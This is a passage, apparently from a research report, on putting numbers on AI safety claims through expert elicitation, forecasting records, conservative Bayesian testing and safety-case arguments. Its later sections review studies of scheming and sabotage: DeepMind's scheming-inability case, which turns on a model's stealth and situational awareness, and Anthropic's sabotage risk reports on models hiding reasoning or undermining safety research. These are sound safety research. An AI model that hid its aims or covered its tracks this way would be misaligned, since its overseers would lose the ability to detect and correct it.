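An expert could achieve good calibration by giving very wide ranges every time, which would help nobody. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which is higher when the expert's probability is concentrated in a small part of the plausible range. Over the four bins, it is:

information = sum of f · ln(f / r)

f is the probability that the expert gives to a bin (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%), and r is the share of the whole range that the bin covers. For a percentage between 0 and 100, 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1 despite their wide span, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

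The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get their weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Suppose experts A, B and C have calibration scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.014 and information scores of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. The products are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.035, so without a cut-off the weights would be about 51%, 46% and 4%. A cut-off of 0.05 removes C and leaves A with 53% and B with 47%. C gave the most precise answers, but they were too often wrong. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the highest score on the test questions.

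The final step is to average the experts' whole probability distributions, using these weights. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can give very misleading results. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while combining their distributions gave a middle estimate close to the true value of 200. Across 570 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging middle estimates gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining whole distributions did, even when every expert had equal weight.

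### How well the method performs

Individual experts do badly on calibration tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields, and about three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Panels do much better. In older data that Hanea and Nane analysed, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05, compared with 6.7% of 222 distributions that combined experts' judgements. However, two-thirds of these combinations weighted experts by their performance and were scored on the same questions used to set the weights.

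A fairer test holds back some questions for scoring. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the data. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result at least as one-sided as 42 of 49 would occur about once in five million times.

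Performance weights beat equal weights on the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the advantage comes from the information score. On the withheld questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, when perfect calibration would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss in exchange for narrower ranges. For a safety claim, the loss may be too large, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst outcomes.

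Researchers have disputed the results since 2008. That year, the decision analyst Robert Clemen withheld one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but they found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that withholding one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. If an analyst withholds one of the tails, the remaining data favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted panel gives the withheld tail a probability of 32%. A withheld head also gets 32%, because the remaining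 data then favour the second expert. Performance weighting therefore looks worse on every question than it really is.

The objection to the scoring method is harder to answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early comparisons for judging the weights by the same formula that produced them, which may have favoured Cooke's method. Testing on withheld questions does not solve this, because the formula stays the same. However, Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that instead measured how close the middle estimate was to the true answer. In 74% of 75 million predictions of withheld answers, it was closer with performance weights than with equal weights. Much of this validation work comes from Cooke and his collaborators, although the data are public.

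Performance weights can also fail in a particular study. In one of the 33 studies, they scored less than half of what equal weights scored on withheld questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, several experts' weights could swing between zero and 100% depending on which questions were withheld.

Experts do seem to differ in skill. For each of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within the panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, when only two or three would be expected if differences in skill were just luck.

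None of these checks uses the questions of interest, because the answers to those questions rarely become known, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge. The method therefore relies on its own linking assumption, that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions of interest.

### The record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has checked several sets of AI predictions against what happened. In 2022 it asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks and nearer events. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other questions. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, including some about AI benchmarks. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

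FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. In a later survey, the median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low, but forecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

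Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some forecasters' explanations suggest that they judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting how much AI would help people in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology tasks related to building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters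 predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the largest errors, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. The trial found no significant difference between novices with and without language models.

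In these records, experts often underestimated how models would score on benchmarks and overestimated how well novices would do with a model's help, so a reader cannot correct for a constant bias. The predictions also concern what models can do, not how often released models cause harm. An expert who forecasts a Cybench score perfectly might still be unable to estimate how many of a million users will receive help with a break-in. The harm rates that OpenAI forecast and registered before releasing GPT-5.4 are closer to what a safety claim needs, but those forecasts came from replaying conversations, not from expert judgement.

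### Turning benchmark results into risk estimates

Estimating the risk from an AI capability requires estimating what people would do with it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, ran a pilot study in which experts used Cybench results to estimate probabilities in a model of cyber risk.

A larger example is FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached various milestones.

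The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. When FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, had already done it. The specialists also estimated that safeguards against misuse and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza with AI's help, and at 0.4% if both measures were also in place.

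The o3 result may not justify the fivefold increase in the specialists' estimate that it implies if taken literally. They may have given such a high figure because they imagined a model from the 2030s, which would also be better at everything else. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because models from the same year as o3 gave novices no measurable help. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

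A median also hides disagreement. In the first of those two surveys, the middle half of the forecasters gave figures between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. A safety report that quoted only the 0.3% median would make the panel look far more certain than it was.

### Panels of simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, and a second panel may give a different answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore tried a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and set the model to give highly varied answers. After each round, every copy received a summary of the others' estimates. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

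The researchers tested the simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all published after the model's training data ended and all with known answers. It was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, who could use more recent information. Its probabilities were also less extreme. But calibration alone is a low standard. If 40% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

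Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have reasons to avoid shutting a system down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme to get around their training. For each objection, the copies' estimates had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a strength, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Their method of combining answers also gives more weight to copies that change their estimates least between rounds, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose answers are more accurate.

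Newer models forecast better than older ones. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the two leading entries both combine several forecasts. One averages eight runs of an xAI model, and the other has different models search for current information before they answer. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professional human forecasters beat the best of 173 automated forecasters on 99 shared questions in a Metaculus contest in early 2026. The contest covered topics such as car deliveries and stock-market listings. Success on these questions is encouraging, but they have plenty of precedents and clear answers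 within months, unlike most questions in a safety case.

### Shared sources, incentives and missing feedback

Averaging many experts' estimates removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 50 is only about as informative as two independent experts, and making the panel larger barely helps. A developer's staff may share errors because they read the same internal results and talk to the same colleagues. Outside reviewers may share those errors because they often depend on documents the developer gives them. Shared errors also occur across professions. In the laboratory trial, the median forecasts of superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists were all too high.

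Staff also have personal reasons to reach a favourable conclusion. They may own shares in the company, want a release to go ahead, or have built the safeguard they are assessing. Even honest staff may examine bad news more critically than good news, or stop looking for problems once the evidence seems sufficient. Outside critics can have the opposite incentive if their funding or reputation depends on finding danger. Nobody knows how much these incentives affect safety judgements, because hardly anyone has compared insiders' probability estimates with later events.

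For catastrophes, it may never be possible to check experts' estimates against outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The first estimate implies a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second implies an 86% chance, so a decade without one is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If the risks stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favour of the first expert.

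### What structure and outside review can correct

Defenders of structured elicitation reply that these faults are a reason to use a better procedure rather than give up on judgement. The evidence supports them on overconfidence. Most individual experts in Cooke's data gave ranges that were too narrow, yet panels that weighted their members equally were on average about as well calibrated as possible. Combining experts' distributions produces a wider range that is more likely to include the truth, but only if the experts disagree. A panel whose members all rely on the same mistaken report will produce a narrow range in the wrong place, and a Delphi panel may remove useful disagreement by encouraging its members to converge.

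The case for outside review has less direct support. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in a developer's safety case because developers inevitably have blind spots, but they base this on argument rather than experiment. FRI's tournament suggests that outsiders without specialist knowledge are not necessarily less accurate, at least on near-term questions, but it does not show that adding them to a panel would correct the bias of a company's own staff.

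A developer could use its next release to test whether its staff are too optimistic. Before the release, staff and outside experts would each give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities that monitoring will soon reveal, such as the rate of invented facts or the number of accounts closed for misuse. Within weeks, the developer could score both groups against the results. Hanea and Nane consider test questions of this kind best for questions about ordinary failures. The scores would be much less informative about who can judge the chance of a catastrophe, since Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another.

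## Combining test results with expert judgement

Tests alone cannot establish very low harm rates, and experts' estimates of such rates are hard to check. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades ago, when software took over tasks that lives depended on. Researchers now apply those engineers' methods to AI.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some flight-control software can fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure by the zero-failure formula, or 342,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the test. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years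 to appear on average with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, removing bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

AI models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real users. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that receives few inputs and runs quickly. But running many copies helps only with harms that show up in a model's output. Tests cannot reproduce a catastrophe that also depends on what criminals, companies and governments do.

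Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether other evidence, such as good engineering practice, could make up the difference. They concluded that combining it with test results helps, but not enough to justify such extreme claims, partly because judgement also depends on experience. An engineer whose earlier systems ran for a few million hours in total can't tell from that experience whether a system fails once in a billion hours or once in 100 million.

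Failure-free testing adds little confidence about periods much longer than the test. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should expect only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it.

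In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini recalls that Littlewood began questioning Airbus's sales claims in the 1980s. The company said its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands, had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Littlewood asked "how exactly did you turn that requirement into a claimed fact?" Strigini also notes that scheduled air travel is very safe. The aircraft may well have met the requirement, but that doesn't mean anyone had good grounds for saying so beforehand.

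### Starting from a single belief

Less extreme targets leave more room for judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the early 1990s, when British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied partly on software for emergency shutdown. The software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

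At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, it was safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is valid. They assumed that an expert would state only one belief, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005", and took the worst case consistent with it. In that case, the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance that it fails on the next demand is then:

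0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

Nearly all of this figure comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To justify a figure of one in 1,000 from judgement alone, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true figure is no higher than one in 10,000.

Just 50 demands without a failure reduce the worst-case probability from 0.0105 to 0.000573, because a system that usually fails would almost certainly have failed by then. The test rules out the very bad systems that the expert could not exclude. It is too short to detect low failure rates, so the estimate still relies on the expert's belief for those. No amount of testing can bring the worst case below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to believe in any lower figure.

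An expert who thinks the software might be completely free of faults can avoid this limit, since a long run of tests without failure makes that more probable. This assumption may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects it for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to language models.

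### The worst-case formula

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and it can also be applied to harm rates. The expert states a probability θ that the harm rate is at most ε. The developer wants to show that the rate is at most b, which is a weaker claim because b is higher than ε. The model then completes n independent trials without a harmful output.

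Infinitely many prior distributions fit the expert's statement. The analysis uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim:

1. It puts the whole probability θ at exactly ε. Of all the rates up to ε, this one is the least likely to produce a clean run, so the good news from the test counts for as little as possible.
2. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. Any rate above b makes the developer's claim false, and the lowest of these rates is the most likely to survive the test. Probability between ε and b would help the developer, because the claim is true there.

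A clean run has probability (1 − ε)^n at the lower rate and (1 − b)^n at the higher one. Bayes' theorem then gives:

worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose ε is 0.00001, b is 0.0001 and n is 10,000. The chance of a clean run is about 0.905 at the lower rate and 0.368 at the higher one. If θ is 0.9, the confidence is:

(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

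The same test gives very different results for experts with different starting beliefs.

| Expert's θ | Confidence before the test | Confidence after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 96% | about 8,300 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | about 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 21% | about 57,100 |

In every row, the test multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 2.46. The rest of the confidence comes from the expert. When a developer reports "96% confidence after 10,000 clean trials", the expert was already 90% confident before any trials were run. Without the expert's judgement, 10,000 clean trials would give 63% statistical confidence, and reaching 95% would take 29,956.

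Prior confidence also affects how much testing self-driving cars need. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% statistical confidence that a car is at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million are enough for someone who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Someone who is only 10% confident of that needs 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

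### What the expert has to get right

The method is conservative about everything the expert does not specify, but it uses the expert's stated confidence, θ, without adjustment. If experts who say they are 90% confident are right only 70% of the time, the correct θ is 0.7 and the 96% falls to 85%. Since most experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated, a developer should show how the result changes with θ.

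Even a confident expert's judgement adds little if b is only slightly higher than ε. With ε at 0.00001, b at 0.000011 and θ at 0.9, it takes about 747,000 clean trials to reach 95% confidence, compared with 272,000 by the ordinary statistical method. No number of trials can support a b below ε.

A single failure can greatly reduce the confidence. For runs that contain failures, Zhao and colleagues also require the expert to give a lowest possible rate. Suppose one of the 10,000 trials produces a harmful output, θ is 0.9, and the expert is certain that the rate is at least one in a million. The worst-case confidence then drops from 96% to about 19%, because the models the expert considers good might have a rate as low as one in a million, and such a model would very rarely fail in 10,000 trials. If the expert can't rule out much lower rates, the confidence falls almost to zero. This is lower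 than most people's real beliefs would justify, and an expert could raise it by saying more about which low rates are plausible.

The expert also needs a good reason for θ. For conventional software, the reasons include a verified design and a careful development process. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can yet prove that a machine-learning system is designed correctly. They suggest basing θ on simpler safety systems around it, such as one that brings a car to a stop. For an AI agent, this might be an ordinary program that prevents it from sending money without approval. Engineers can check such a program far more thoroughly than they can check the model, but it does not protect against other harms.

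Taking the prior from an earlier model can produce too much confidence, even if everyone agrees that the new model is safer. Suppose the old model was equally likely to have a harm rate of one in a million or one in 100, and the developer has reduced the worse possibility to one in 10,000 in the new model. The new model is at least as safe, but its worse possibility is harder to detect by testing. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the old prior gives an expected harm rate of about 1.4 in a million, because a rate of one in 100 would almost certainly have produced a failure. The correct prior for the new model gives about 48 in a million, because 1,000 trials are unlikely to reveal a rate of one in 10,000.

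### When a clean result casts doubt on the test

The formula also assumes that the grader recognises every harmful output and that the trials represent real use. Bishop and colleagues note that an assessor is never certain of such assumptions, and that allowing for the doubt usually requires more judgement. The simplest method is to multiply the assessor's confidence in the claim if the assumptions hold by their confidence that the assumptions do hold, which gives a minimum for overall confidence. If these are 96% and 90% after seeing the results, the minimum is only about 86%.

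More testing can even make matters worse. In an invented example, an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. The assessor is 99% sure that the automated grader works. If the grader is broken, it never flags anything.

| Trials with nothing flagged | Confidence in the lower harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% |
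| 1,000,000 | 50.1% |

The first 10,000 trials are good evidence for the lower rate. But even a model with that rate should produce about ten harmful outputs in a million trials. If the grader has flagged none, it is almost certainly broken, and the assessor knows no more about the model than before the tests. A developer could avoid this by regularly adding known harmful outputs to the sample and checking that the grader flags them.

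The trials may also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the conservative method to this case by using the expert's beliefs about whether failures tend to follow one another. This makes the assumption about correlation explicit, but requires another difficult judgement from the expert.

### Carrying confidence through a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, and confidence in the conclusion depends on all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, separates the logic of the argument from the probabilities. Each step must be deductive, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if the supporting claims are. A "side-claim" states why the step is valid. Reviewers search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. Until they resolve a defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt, the claim it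 affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

Only then does anyone calculate a probability. Assurance 2.0 offers two methods:

- The product method multiplies the confidence in all the parts, which is correct if they are independent.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Two parts with 95% confidence each have doubts of 5%, so the result is 90%.

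Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three claims supported it:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five days
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of its main safety claim becoming false

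Each of the three claims had its own evidence and side-claim, and another side-claim connected all three to the conclusion, making seven parts. Barrett and colleagues asked how confident a developer would have to be in each part to reach 95% confidence overall. Adding the doubts gives 1 − 0.05/7, and multiplying the confidences gives the seventh root of 0.95. Both are about 99.3%.

Confidence of 99.3% is a very demanding standard for a claim about what staff will do in an emergency. An expert would have to make about 420 correct judgements in a row to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that their judgements are right at least 99.3% of the time. A whole safety case with 100 parts would need even more, about 99.95% for each part.

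### Testing the assumption of independence

The seven parts are not independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may cover monitoring, updating the safety case and shutting down the model. If the company cuts the budget, all three may suffer. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts doesn't require it. However the parts are related, the chance that at least one is false can never exceed the sum of the parts' separate chances of being false.

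The next table shows the confidence in a conclusion that needs all seven parts, under different assumptions about how their failures overlap.

| Confidence in each part | Failures never overlap | Independent failures | All parts fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |

The sum of doubts gives the lowest figure in each row. When confidence in each part is very high, assuming independence barely raises that figure, so the finding of 99.3% doesn't depend on the assumption. The assumption matters much more at lower levels of confidence. Shared causes of failure also help here, because a conclusion that needs every part is no worse off if several fail at once than if only one does. A developer could justify more than 95% by giving evidence that the parts would mostly fail together.

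The calculation is also pessimistic because it treats the conclusion as false whenever any part is false, even though the developer could detect an attack a day late, update the safety case in two days and still meet the seven-day limit. If the figures for the parts are right, the result is therefore a lower bound on confidence in the conclusion.

### Two arguments for the same claim

When a developer offers several arguments that would each be enough alone, shared causes of failure lower confidence in the claim because they can make the arguments fail together. If the causes are separate, another argument may still support the claim when one fails. A British defence standard recommended two different arguments for this reason, but according to Bishop and colleagues it did not specify how much confidence the second one adds.

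Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Now suppose that both arguments rely on the same AI grader, and that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from the chance that this grader is unreliable. The chance that both fail is then about 2.1%. The second argument still reduces the doubt by more than half, but adding more arguments that use the same grader can't reduce it below 2%.

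Replayed conversations and red-team attacks, for example, may each reveal weaknesses that the other misses. They give much less independent support if the same model grades both, or if the tested model recognises both as tests. Evidence from the model's internals would add more if it did not depend on the model's answers. Limits on who can use the model could strengthen the case further, because they can prevent harm even when everyone has misjudged the model.

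Software engineers hoped to make reliable systems by asking separate teams to write the same program and letting the versions vote, but they learned how easily people overestimate independence. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, its chance of failing in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

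Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams can make the same mistakes, perhaps because they find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI developers who use one model to check another should expect the two to share mistakes if they were trained on much the same data.

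Testing cannot establish whether very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two software versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and greatly underestimate the risk. An assessor has to base any claim that two lines of evidence are independent on how they work. Reading the arguments is often an easier way to find what they have in common than collecting more results.

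### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that proponents usually supported a method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They showed that the methods could give implausible answers too, and concluded that engineers should not rely on them for critical systems without further validation.

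An engineer who is 95% confident in a claim might split it into two smaller claims and give each 95%. The product method then lowers the calculated confidence to 90%, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough safety cases will therefore tend to get lower scores. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to compensate by raising the figure by hand, but the result then depends on how large an adjustment the analyst chooses.

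The two methods can also give very different results. In one illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three pieces of evidence in their fragment. With their figures for the side-claims, the product method gave 20% confidence in the conclusion and the sum of doubts gave zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some of this. They advise caution with absolute figures, recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems, and consider it meaningful only after reviewers have checked the logic. Its defenders see other uses for it, such as finding the weakest part of an argument, comparing two ways of arguing for the same claim, or deciding when more work would add little.

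Bishop and colleagues defend putting a number on confidence by citing Sizewell, where the regulators had not done so. Nobody could say how confident they were in the figure they accepted, how confident they needed to be, or what they had assumed about the chance that it was wrong. Strigini adds that writing an argument in terms of probability can expose an outlandish claim, and can show which more modest claim might be provable and what evidence it would need.

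These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't meet the demand for validation, because an analyst can use the calculation to find a weak premise even if the final number is wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference has somewhat stronger support because its formula is a theorem, so the stated confidence is a true minimum if the inputs are right. A method that combines the parts of a safety case can give a wrong result even with accurate inputs, because the argument may be missing a part.

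### Safety cases for frontier AI

Recent work on the most capable AI models suggests that missing or weak premises are the more urgent problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

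DeepMind argued that a model with hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it was as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough. Tests on simpler tasks indicated that Gemini did not meet both conditions. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth, and found two. In 2012, a faulty software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

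These examples weaken DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. They don't refute the whole argument, because both were accidents, and a model that planned such a change might still have to hide its intentions from reviewers. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls below this threshold, but the reviewers estimate that the CrowdStrike failure cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

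Better test results for Gemini could not have revealed this weakness, because the tests measured stealth and the doubt was about whether harm requires stealth. The reviewers also tried a formal method for scoring how strongly the evidence supported the claims. The two people who used it found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". This fits the more modest case that defenders make for using numbers.

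In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier AI rely too much on tests of a finished model. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, rather than because it survived its tests, and birdstrike tests are only one step in the argument that it is safe. They also object that the template behind the seven-part example gives evidence for its claim of no risk from new types of cyberattack but no argument connecting the two.

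Evidence from development could give experts better grounds for their starting confidence. A developer might show that it removed dangerous material from the training data and that the model learned less of it as a result. But AI developers know much less about how training decisions affect rare behaviour than aircraft engineers know about how design decisions affect an engine's strength, so a careful process may justify only a modest increase in θ.

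Confidence also has to be updated when the model changes. DeepMind's safety case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and stealth abilities. Its reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the company will be working to improve them. They recommend that such a safety case list the observations that would invalidate it.

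## Confidence statements in published risk reports

A developer writing a risk report has to turn test results, arguments and guesses into a rating. Anthropic has done this several times since October 2025. The table shows its ratings over time for the risk from misaligned models, which act on aims their developer did not intend.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
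| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed sabotage risk, their term for the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by quietly undermining safety research. The full text, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), relies mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025.

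METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three main claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next

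The claim about complex tasks rests largely on tests, in which Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. The claim about goals depends much more on judgement, because no test measures how often a model has hidden goals.

Bowman and colleagues were only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. They could still call the risk very low, because a catastrophe would require both judgements to be wrong and the safeguards to fail. But the two errors could easily occur together, since a model that was better at deception than anyone realised might also be hiding its goals.

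METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main doubt was that the tests might have missed misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the doubt only slightly reduced its confidence. It also asked Anthropic to say which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different. Without that information, readers can't tell what the rating depends on.

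### Measurements and judgements in February 2026

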